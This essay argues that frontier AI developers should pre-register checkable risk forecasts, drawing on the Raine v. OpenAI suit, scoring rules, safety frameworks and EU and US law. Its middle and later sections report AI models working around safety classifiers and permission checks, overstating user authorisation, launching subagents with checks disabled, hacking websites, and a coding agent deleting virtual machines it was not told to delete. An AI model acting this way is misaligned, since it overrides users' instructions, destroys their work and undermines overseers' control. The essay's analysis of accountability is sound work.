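# Pre-registered risk forecasts as a way to hold frontier AI developers to account

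## Claims that a harm was unforeseeable, and the proposal to record forecasts in advance

A pre-registered forecast is a probability or rate for a defined event, recorded with a date before anyone knows the outcome, in a place where its author cannot quietly alter it. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a drug trial's main outcome before enrolling patients, so that they cannot switch to a more flattering one afterwards. Under the proposal, frontier AI developers would record forecasts of the ways their models might fail. If a model later harmed someone and its developer claimed that nobody could have foreseen it, a court or regulator could look up the developer's forecast, though it might not match what the developer had actually expected.

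### The plea in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Insurance Journal listed their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son prepare his death. OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco Superior Court on 25 November 2025.

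OpenAI raised foreseeability in one sentence of that answer. It pleaded that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the text that Futurism took from NBC News. Lawyers plead in lists like this to preserve every possible defence, and unforeseeability was only one part of OpenAI's case. The company also denied that ChatGPT caused the death, pointing to risk factors that predated Adam's use of the product and to more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* recounts the company's further argument that he had broken its rules, which required him to have a parent's permission and prohibited him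 from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The parents' *First Amended Complaint* similarly opens by describing how Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, as millions of other teenagers do.

More than a year later, "unforeseeable use" is still an assertion in a filing. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI on 3 February. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed it. The order also froze the cases until a trial judge took them over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership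 team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. By 1 December 2026 he had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, which would put it beyond product liability law and its stricter standards.

### Why the plea is hard to test

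Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how narrowly it is described. OpenAI could plainly have foreseen that a teenager would talk to ChatGPT about suicide, since it had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm. Its own count of 100 referrals also supports this. But almost nothing is foreseeable when described in enough detail, such as that these safeguards would fail with this boy at this point in these conversations. A more useful question, between these extremes, is how often OpenAI expected its safeguards to fail with a user in this state. If nobody wrote down an answer before release, both sides have to reconstruct one.

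The plaintiffs who petitioned for coordination called ChatGPT's human-like design "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users", and predicted that the cases would involve terabytes of electronic data and depositions of numerous witnesses. A lawyer searching that much data will usually find an employee who was worried. The other side will then find colleagues who were not, or show that the employee also worried about many other things. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it, will also affect what witnesses remember. None of this evidence gives a figure for how likely the company thought the failure was.

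A recorded forecast would not change some disputes about foresight, because they concern whether the developer could have foreseen what one person would do. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned. By contrast, families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities and that officials responsible for public relations overruled the team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A forecast that some small share of violent conversations will get past the safeguards could not have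 identified either user, but it could show whether the developer expected failures of that kind, and how many.

### What the proposal asks for

An entry written with a case like Raine in mind might forecast, to use invented figures, that in the ninety days after release the model will supply information about suicide methods in 2 of every 10,000 conversations in which a user states an intention to kill himself. The developer would lodge the entry with an outside body the day before release. After the ninety days, auditors would read a random sample of those conversations and count how many times the model supplied such information.

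A pre-registered forecast therefore needs four parts: a defined failure, a probability, a dated record and a later check. If a company says only that it "recognised the risk" of a failure, it may have put the chance at one in ten or one in a billion. If it gives a probability but does not define the failure, it can argue that what happened was something else. The dated record guards against later editing. Without a check, the developer faces no consequences for a bad forecast, and the check needs a resolution rule, written beforehand, that sets out what evidence will decide whether the failure occurred and who will judge it.

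Executives' remarks about AI risk do not meet this standard, even when they include a percentage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going very badly for the world at about 25%. This estimate is evidence of what Amodei believes, but it does not refer to a particular failure of a particular model or include a deadline, and nobody has the job of deciding whether he was right.

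The safety thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are rules that require each company to add certain protections before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A developer can follow these rules fully without ever stating how likely it thinks the protections are to fail, which is the quantity in dispute once somebody has been hurt.

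### Three earlier versions

OpenAI itself made the first well-known attempt, in the technical report on its GPT-4 model of March 2023. Before the model had finished training, and using only information available before training began, the company registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The method was extrapolation. OpenAI took smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their pass rates, meaning the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. It then fitted a curve of the form

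−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and α and k are constants estimated from the small models. With k positive, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as C grows, so pass rates climb towards 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each. The predictions came out close, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. The report was candid that some abilities resist this treatment. On one task, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than by how it happened to turn out, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

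OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. But registration did not become a routine part of model releases, and when OpenAI returned to registered forecasts in 2026, it forecast misbehaviour instead of capabilities. The third part of the 2023 exercise was also weak. Outsiders learned of the predictions and the results in the same document, so they had to take OpenAI's word on when the predictions were registered and on whether any others had gone badly.

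In April 2024, Alan Chan proposed a version of the idea that a regulator could use, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He worried that developers test a model under a narrow range of conditions and then release it into a much wider one, and he proposed a "prediction evaluation" to address this. In his main example, a developer submits a model and its test results for a licence. The regulator builds a new set of tests, similar in kind but more varied, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer, in a monitored room where it cannot run the tests, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does. If the developer does little better than chance, it does not understand how its own results carry over to new conditions, and the regulator might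 demand more testing, impose closer monitoring or block the release.

This has a large advantage over forecasting harm in the world because the predictions can be checked at once. But Chan acknowledged that a worried developer could simply run more tests and skip the predictions. He also warned that, because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse for society than overestimating it, a regulator would want to penalise underestimates more, which would lead developers to overestimate everything. He suggested grading the reasoning as well as the answer, or watching for developers who consistently guess high. The licensing regime was hypothetical, and prediction evaluations have remained a proposal.

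The most ambitious and least developed version of the proposal came up in 2023 on an online forum for AI safety. Participants wanted each lab to publish an estimate of the risk from its own systems. One suggested format, with made-up numbers, gave a 3% chance that the lab's AI would kill over a billion people within five years. Others objected that a lab that published such a figure would lose customers to a rival that didn't. The reply was that chief executives had already said similar things in interviews without apparent harm to their companies. One participant proposed that the labs publish simultaneously, but noted that antitrust law might prevent this. A participant who later reviewed the discussion found that no lab had published such an estimate. Even if one had, the estimate would have been nearly impossible to grade, because five years without a billion deaths would be the expected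 outcome whether the true risk was 3% or 0.003%.

### Rates, probabilities and scores

A probability is the chance that an event will happen, such as a model helping to cause a particular disaster within a year. A rate is how often something happens across many occasions, such as the number of failures per million conversations. The difference is large for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the petition for coordination. If each user has one conversation a week and a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, there will be about 70 failures a week. The probability of at least one failure in n independent conversations, at rate r, is 1 − (1 − r)^n, which here is so close to 1 that forecasting it would be pointless. For widely used products and small failures, the informative forecast is therefore a rate. Probabilities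 suit events so large or so rare that what matters is whether they happen at all.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if a developer gives a failure a 10% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Even a record of twenty forecasts can mislead. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of twenty independent events will see none of them happen about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and will then seem to have exaggerated the risks.

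Good calibration is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that one model in ten has some defect can say "10%" for every model and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which models to worry about. Scoring rules grade each forecast against its outcome, so a forecaster who can tell the cases apart scores better. Two rules are standard, and lower scores are better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

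A forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if the event happens. If it does not happen, the scores are (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
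| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters a good deal for rare and serious failures. When a failure happens, the Brier score gives a developer who forecast 1% almost the same penalty as one who forecast 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty.

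Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A developer who believes the chance is 10% but reports 1% expects a worse score, 0.098 instead of 0.090.

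Many natural-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a developer who believed the chance was 10% would do best by reporting zero. The yes-or-no answers in Chan's example have a related weakness when failures are rare. A developer who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 0.1% will both answer "no". If 99 in 100 tests go well, a developer who always answers "no" is 99% accurate without having shown any understanding.

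### What would have to go right

For recorded forecasts to help in a case like Raine, the developer must first be able to name the failure beforehand. A forecast about safeguards failing with suicidal users would have directly countered OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable, but not its denial of causation. A list that omitted the failure might have strengthened the claim of unforeseeability. Someone must also estimate how often the failure will occur. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will almost certainly not appear in a test of a hundred thousand, yet at ChatGPT's scale it reaches people every week. It is also unclear whether anyone can score the forecast afterwards, when the outcomes are few and most of the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

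Given the algebra above, honesty seems to be the harder problem. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score, and a developer facing 33 lawsuits has more pressing concerns. It may report a number other than its true estimate because of who will read it, and the most important readers may be jurors. If jurors treat any figure above zero as a confession, a developer that recorded an honest 1% will fare worse than one that recorded nothing. Developers will also learn to report small figures if jurors accept them as an excuse.

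## What AI developers record today and what the law requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that ties extra protections to dangerous capabilities. They also publish a system card or similar document on a model's tests and risks with major releases. These publications usually include two of the four parts of a pre-registered forecast, a public date and, often, a fairly well described failure. They seldom give a probability, and even more rarely include a planned check against later events. European and Californian law now requires the largest developers to write down much of this, but lets them express risk in words instead of numbers.

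### Risk ratings in words

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model and, at intervals, a risk report on all its models. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and conduct up to 15 July. Much of it concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model is inclined to do things a reasonable person would object to. Anthropic is concerned that a system might act in ways that make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely if people rely on it heavily and it has access to sensitive assets and some ability to hide what it does.

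As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in his newsletter on AI, the company treats this risk as the catastrophic harm it should expect after its protections have done their work. It distinguishes misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each of them the risk is a product:

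risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm that protections fail to stop)

Mowshowitz accepts this as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic's main claims use words instead of numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and any catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which leaves 5%. Both are ordinary readings, but the results differ by a factor of about 17. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles this problem by tying each phrase to a range, so "very unlikely" always means a chance of 10% or less.

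Verbal probabilities also make it hard to see how each step of an argument supports the next. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. From two of them it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring claims can add up to a very reassuring case if they draw on separate evidence, but if they draw on the same evidence, together they should be little more reassuring than the strongest one alone. If Anthropic gave numbers, readers could see how independent it had assumed the claims to be.

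Anthropic's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment has moved up and down by one step this year. In February the rating was "very low". In June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for them rated the risk "low", while the body rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, sixteen days after publication. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). No event between June and August could have shown readers which rating was right.

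The incidents behind the August change were serious. By Mowshowitz's account, models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It still maintained that its arguments supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. I don't think the incidents proved the February rating wrong, since the rating concerned catastrophes and none occurred. But that also makes the rating a poor record. If Anthropic had forecast in February how many times a model under test would break into an outside system by July, anyone could have compared the forecast with the three incidents.

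Anthropic did revise one of its own risk ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that when the company found the gap, it changed a rating it had given in February from "very low" to "low". Nobody had built a weapon, but Anthropic had been wrong about which of its safeguards were running, and that kind of error can be checked for without waiting for a disaster. A register of forecasts could usefully include claims about safeguards ("this filter will run on at least 99.9% of contractor conversations"), because they turn out to be false more often than the conclusions that rest on them. In this case, however, Anthropic held the necessary logs, and outsiders learned of the gap because the company chose to disclose it.

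### Thresholds, passed or not

The second common way to state risk is to define a level of capability and report whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, uses two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it concedes that this is hard to say with full confidence, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2.

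Some of the tests behind these judgements have numerical pass marks. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a task that involves evading DNA synthesis companies' screening, even the "low concern" mark required success with all ten target pathogens, and the model succeeded with one. These marks are good examples of how to define an event beforehand, but Anthropic did not also predict which marks the model would pass, as Alan Chan's "prediction evaluations" would require.

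The higher threshold depends on judgement. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No rating reached 4, and Anthropic also weighed weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. In November, the company judged that its next models also fell below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but asked what higher number would have triggered it. A developer that has not answered this in advance has no resolution rule, so a bet on the result could not be settled.

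Thresholds can also change. The August risk report reworded two of them, one on novel weapons and one on the automation of AI research. In Mowshowitz's view, the new weapons threshold is narrower because it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, not other routes to the same end. He expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but doesn't seem dangerous, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects leading developers to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss. This may be a sensible way to run a safety policy, but it would invalidate a forecast, because the definition of the forecast event has to stay the same throughout.

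Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, which has made it easier to argue with because the company and its critics can dispute the same quantity. That isn't true of arguments over whether a risk is "low" or "very low". In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for saying that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, one of which was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Early in November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that the 5.2 models had not crossed the threshold either. The dispute isn't settled, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the speed of research.

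OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses thresholds, the highest of which for cybersecurity is "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The warning was admirably prompt, but it was uninformative as a forecast, because "cannot rule out" is compatible with a chance of 2% or of 95% and would have been true whatever later tests found.

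Four weeks later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and said that it did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without human direction. An outside tester with access to the model could show this to be false, but would first have to decide how many systems count as "many". A victim's lawyer would want to know how often OpenAI's safeguards will stop a criminal from using the ability, which the test would not measure.

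Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", the points at which the company thinks a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Version 3.1, dated April 2026, adds a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for early warning. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant. The result for an individual model is again its position relative to a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of the document. Such an alert is close to a forecast, because it warns that the critical level may be near. To make it a forecast, Google would have to state the date by which it expects one of its models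 to reach that level.

### Measured rates

System cards contain some exact figures for misbehaviour. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release and found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model also launched subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

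This figure is for a named failure and comes from real use, but it describes the past and gives only an upper limit. For a company running a million completions a day, a limit of 0.01% means at most 100 cases a day, and the true number could be 90 or 3. Anthropic could turn the figure into a forecast with very little extra work, by predicting the rate for the first ninety days after release and then running the same monitoring again. OpenAI did roughly this in 2026 with its deployment simulations, which replay past user conversations through an unreleased model. So the obstacle for other developers doesn't seem to be mainly technical, at least for failures common enough to be counted.

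The dates on all these documents are fairly reliable but depend on the companies' good faith. OpenAI (2026) adds dated notes to its system card for GPT-6 Astra when it changes the text, as Anthropic did with the June correction. But both companies keep these documents on their own websites and could edit them without adding a note, though someone with an archived copy might notice. A forecast meant for use in court should not have to rely on someone noticing, and lodging a copy with an outside body would cost almost nothing.

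### Reviews of the argument

Anthropic has invited METR to review parts of its risk reports, and METR has sometimes disagreed with the company. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this rating. METR's criticism carried more weight than an outsider's would because it had seen additional non-public material.

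A review of this kind can test within weeks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. That is an advantage over forecasting a catastrophe that may never happen, because nobody could score the forecast for decades. But the reviewer depends on the developer. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

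The same problem would arise with forecasts. An auditor who needs the developer's permission to publish a bad score can do little to hold the developer to account, and the developer would be most likely to refuse when the score was most important.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so on paper anyone who assesses a risk under the Act has to consider a probability. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They will also have to estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers uses outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A use can therefore be foreseeable even if it breaks the provider's rules. These duties do not yet apply, and they do not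 require a numerical estimate.

The Act has separate rules, already in force, for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health and safety. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security requires two different estimates.

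The first is an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The estimate may take almost any form. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as an unlikely event with a high impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore meet the formal requirement with the kind of rating Anthropic already uses. The Code also does not require the estimate to specify a period within which the harm would occur.

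The second estimate is about timing. Signatories sort each of these risks into tiers, usually by capability, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This estimate has nearly all the parts of a pre-registered forecast, because it says when a defined event will happen and can be checked within a few years, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

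OpenAI's experience in August shows that such an estimate would still need to define what counts as reaching a tier. Suppose a company whose best model is one tier below "Critical" records a 50% chance of reaching "Critical" by the end of August 2026. If its history then runs like Astra's, it announces on 7 August that it cannot rule out critical capabilities and on 3 September that the model has them. Whether the model reached the tier by the deadline depends on which announcement counts. The company is free to define its own tiers, so it would also judge its own forecast unless it had settled this beforehand.

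Few people would notice if a signatory's estimates were wrong. Signatories send their frameworks and reports on individual models to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties under the Act or for supplying incorrect or misleading information. There is rightly no penalty for an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. However, estimates are not scored, so a signatory that misses by three years every time faces no automatic consequence.

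### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to state a probability in any of these documents.

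The law covers only the largest harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The death of Adam Raine falls far outside this definition, as would a thousand similar deaths in separate conversations. The word "foreseeable" also makes the definition somewhat circular, because the developer makes the first judgement about what it can foresee, and that judgement determines what it has to assess.

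One rule in SB 53 would apply to numerical forecasts. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that publishes an honest estimate of 1% is protected even if the disaster happens. A developer would lose that protection if it published 1% while its internal analysis put the chance at 10%. It would be much safer publishing "low", because a prosecutor would struggle to show that a 10% chance is not low. This gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer words to numbers.

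The law also produces a record of some outcomes. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports would be useful for scoring forecasts, but the statute doesn't connect them to the developers' earlier assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks but not to give probabilities. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. False statements count as violations but, as in California, an estimate that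 proves wrong is not in itself a violation.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to gather the missing data on the likelihood of events such as a loss of control over a model. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law. Even if it did, the estimates would be the government's and would not show a court what the developer itself had expected.

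Securities rules also require companies that sell shares to the American public to discuss, in their prospectuses, the material factors that make the investment risky. The rules don't require them to say how likely each one is, so the safest course for a company is to list every risk its lawyers can think of and say that each "may" or "could" occur. Because the list is public and dated, it can embarrass a company that later calls a listed harm unimaginable. But readers can't tell from it whether a developer expected the harm every week or thought it barely possible.

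The table compares these records on five points.

| Record | Named failure | Number | Time window | Public date | Later comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Yes, in broad categories | Main claims in words | None for the overall rating | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic has revised its own ratings |
| Anthropic, September system card | Yes, e.g. working around classifiers | Measured rate, under 0.01% | Past use only | 1 September 2026 | No forecast of that rate to compare |
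| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra overview | A capability | Threshold met | None for the threshold | 3 September 2026 | Outsiders with access could test the capability |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | A capability | Alert threshold met, critical level not | None for the threshold | Yes | Outsiders with access could test the capability |
| EU Code, risk estimate | Yes, at least four risks | Optional | Not required | Summary only, where necessary | No score required |
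| EU Code, timing estimate | Exceeding the highest tier reached so far | Date range or distribution | Yes | Summary only, where necessary | Possible, but no score required |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | Not required | Not required | Yes | Incident reports, not linked to estimates |
| Share prospectus | Yes, often broadly | Not required | Not required | Yes | None required |

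## Defining a failure so that a forecast of it can be checked

To turn one of these records into a pre-registered forecast, a developer would first need to define the failure so that an outsider could identify it in a log file. A case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.6*, shows why this is difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol was working as a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a computer with little supervision. Its user had permitted it to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost.

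It isn't obvious whether this agent "destroyed a user's data". The user had asked it to delete machines, though not these ones, and nobody seems to have been certain that anything was lost. Whoever writes a register entry has to settle such questions before they come up.

### A sample entry

The following entry is invented, including all its figures.

| Part | Invented entry for a coding agent that destroys a user's data |
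|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes files, databases or virtual machines that existed before the session and that the user did not tell it to delete. An instruction covers an item if it names the item or if a competent engineer would read it as including the item. |
| Severity threshold | For at least one deleted item, the logs show no intact backup or earlier version. |
| Exposure | Sessions in which the agent had permission to delete existing items. A session ends after an hour without activity. |
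| Window | The 90 days from general release. |
| Safeguards assumed | The agent asks before deleting anything outside the project folder. Sessions in which the user has switched this off do not count. |
| Forecast | 40 failures per million sessions, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 15 and 110. |
| Resolution rule | The auditor draws 500,000 eligible sessions at random. Software sets aside those in which the agent deleted nothing that predated the session. Two engineers read the rest separately, and a third settles disagreements. Sessions that the logs leave undecided count as failures. |
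| Adjudicator | An audit firm named in the entry, which publishes the count without needing the developer's consent. |
| Amendments | The registry adds dated notes below the original text, which stays in place. Nobody may change the event, threshold or exposure after release. If the developer changes the safeguards, the entry closes that day and the auditor scores the sessions so far. |

At the forecast rate of 40 per million, the sample would contain about 20 failures. If the auditor found 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 62 per million, so the estimate is precise enough to tell a forecast of 40 from a forecast of 4. If the agent deletes something older than the session in 2% of sessions, the engineers will have to read 10,000 sessions. That much work for one entry is a reason to keep the register short.

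The event leaves out overwriting, even though it can destroy data just as thoroughly, because coding agents routinely overwrite files when they edit. If it were included, the engineers would have to read nearly every session. A developer could add a second entry for overwritten databases.

The severity threshold is also a compromise between what matters to users and what an auditor can check. Users probably care most about how many hours of work they lost, but an auditor can't determine that from a log. According to Mowshowitz, the third level of OpenAI's own scale covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". This is close to what matters, but two auditors could easily disagree about what a reasonable user would anticipate.

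A developer could make almost any failure rate look small through its choice of exposure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions at this third level in about 0.25% of simulated coding tasks. Mowshowitz considers that a lot, and notes that the tasks were mostly complex. If OpenAI had divided the same failures by all ChatGPT conversations, most of which give the model nothing to circumvent, the rate would have looked negligible. In the invented entry, if only one session in 50 gives the agent permission to delete, counting every session would turn 40 per million into 0.8 per million, although the number of failures would be the same.

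Safeguards have to be part of the entry because they change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 11 June it had altered a safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems, which now passes such requests to an older model. It logged the change and rewrote the relevant descriptions throughout the system card, except where the card discussed the model's welfare. That is reasonable for a document that tells customers how a product works, but a forecast has to keep its original text so that readers can tell which safeguards the developer had in mind when it chose its number. Closing the entry also lets a developer fix a problem promptly without making its forecast inaccurate.

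The case of the three machines would count as a failure under the invented entry. The user had named other machines, so the deletion was unauthorised, and doubt about the work on machine 6 counts against the developer. The rule about doubt is harsh, but the developer designs the logs and can remove the doubt by keeping better ones.

### How narrowly to describe the failure

The same case fits several descriptions, and the forecast for each would be very different.

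| Description | Forecast before release | Would the case count? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes damage | Nearly certain | Yes, as would almost any mishap |
| The agent deletes something without authority | A rate that auditors can measure | Yes |
| The agent cannot find the item it should delete and deletes another | A lower rate that auditors can measure | Yes |
| The agent deletes this user's machines 5, 6 and 7 | Nearly zero | Yes, and nothing else ever would |

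At OpenAI's rate of 0.25%, the chance of at least one serious circumvention in 2,000 similar tasks is 1 − 0.9975^2000, or 99.3%. So if a developer registered the forecast "the agent will at some point do something its user strongly objects to", it would be right soon after release, but the forecast would be uninformative. A forecast can also be too specific. No developer would think to register the loss of three particular machines, and if one did, its probability estimate would be too small to check.

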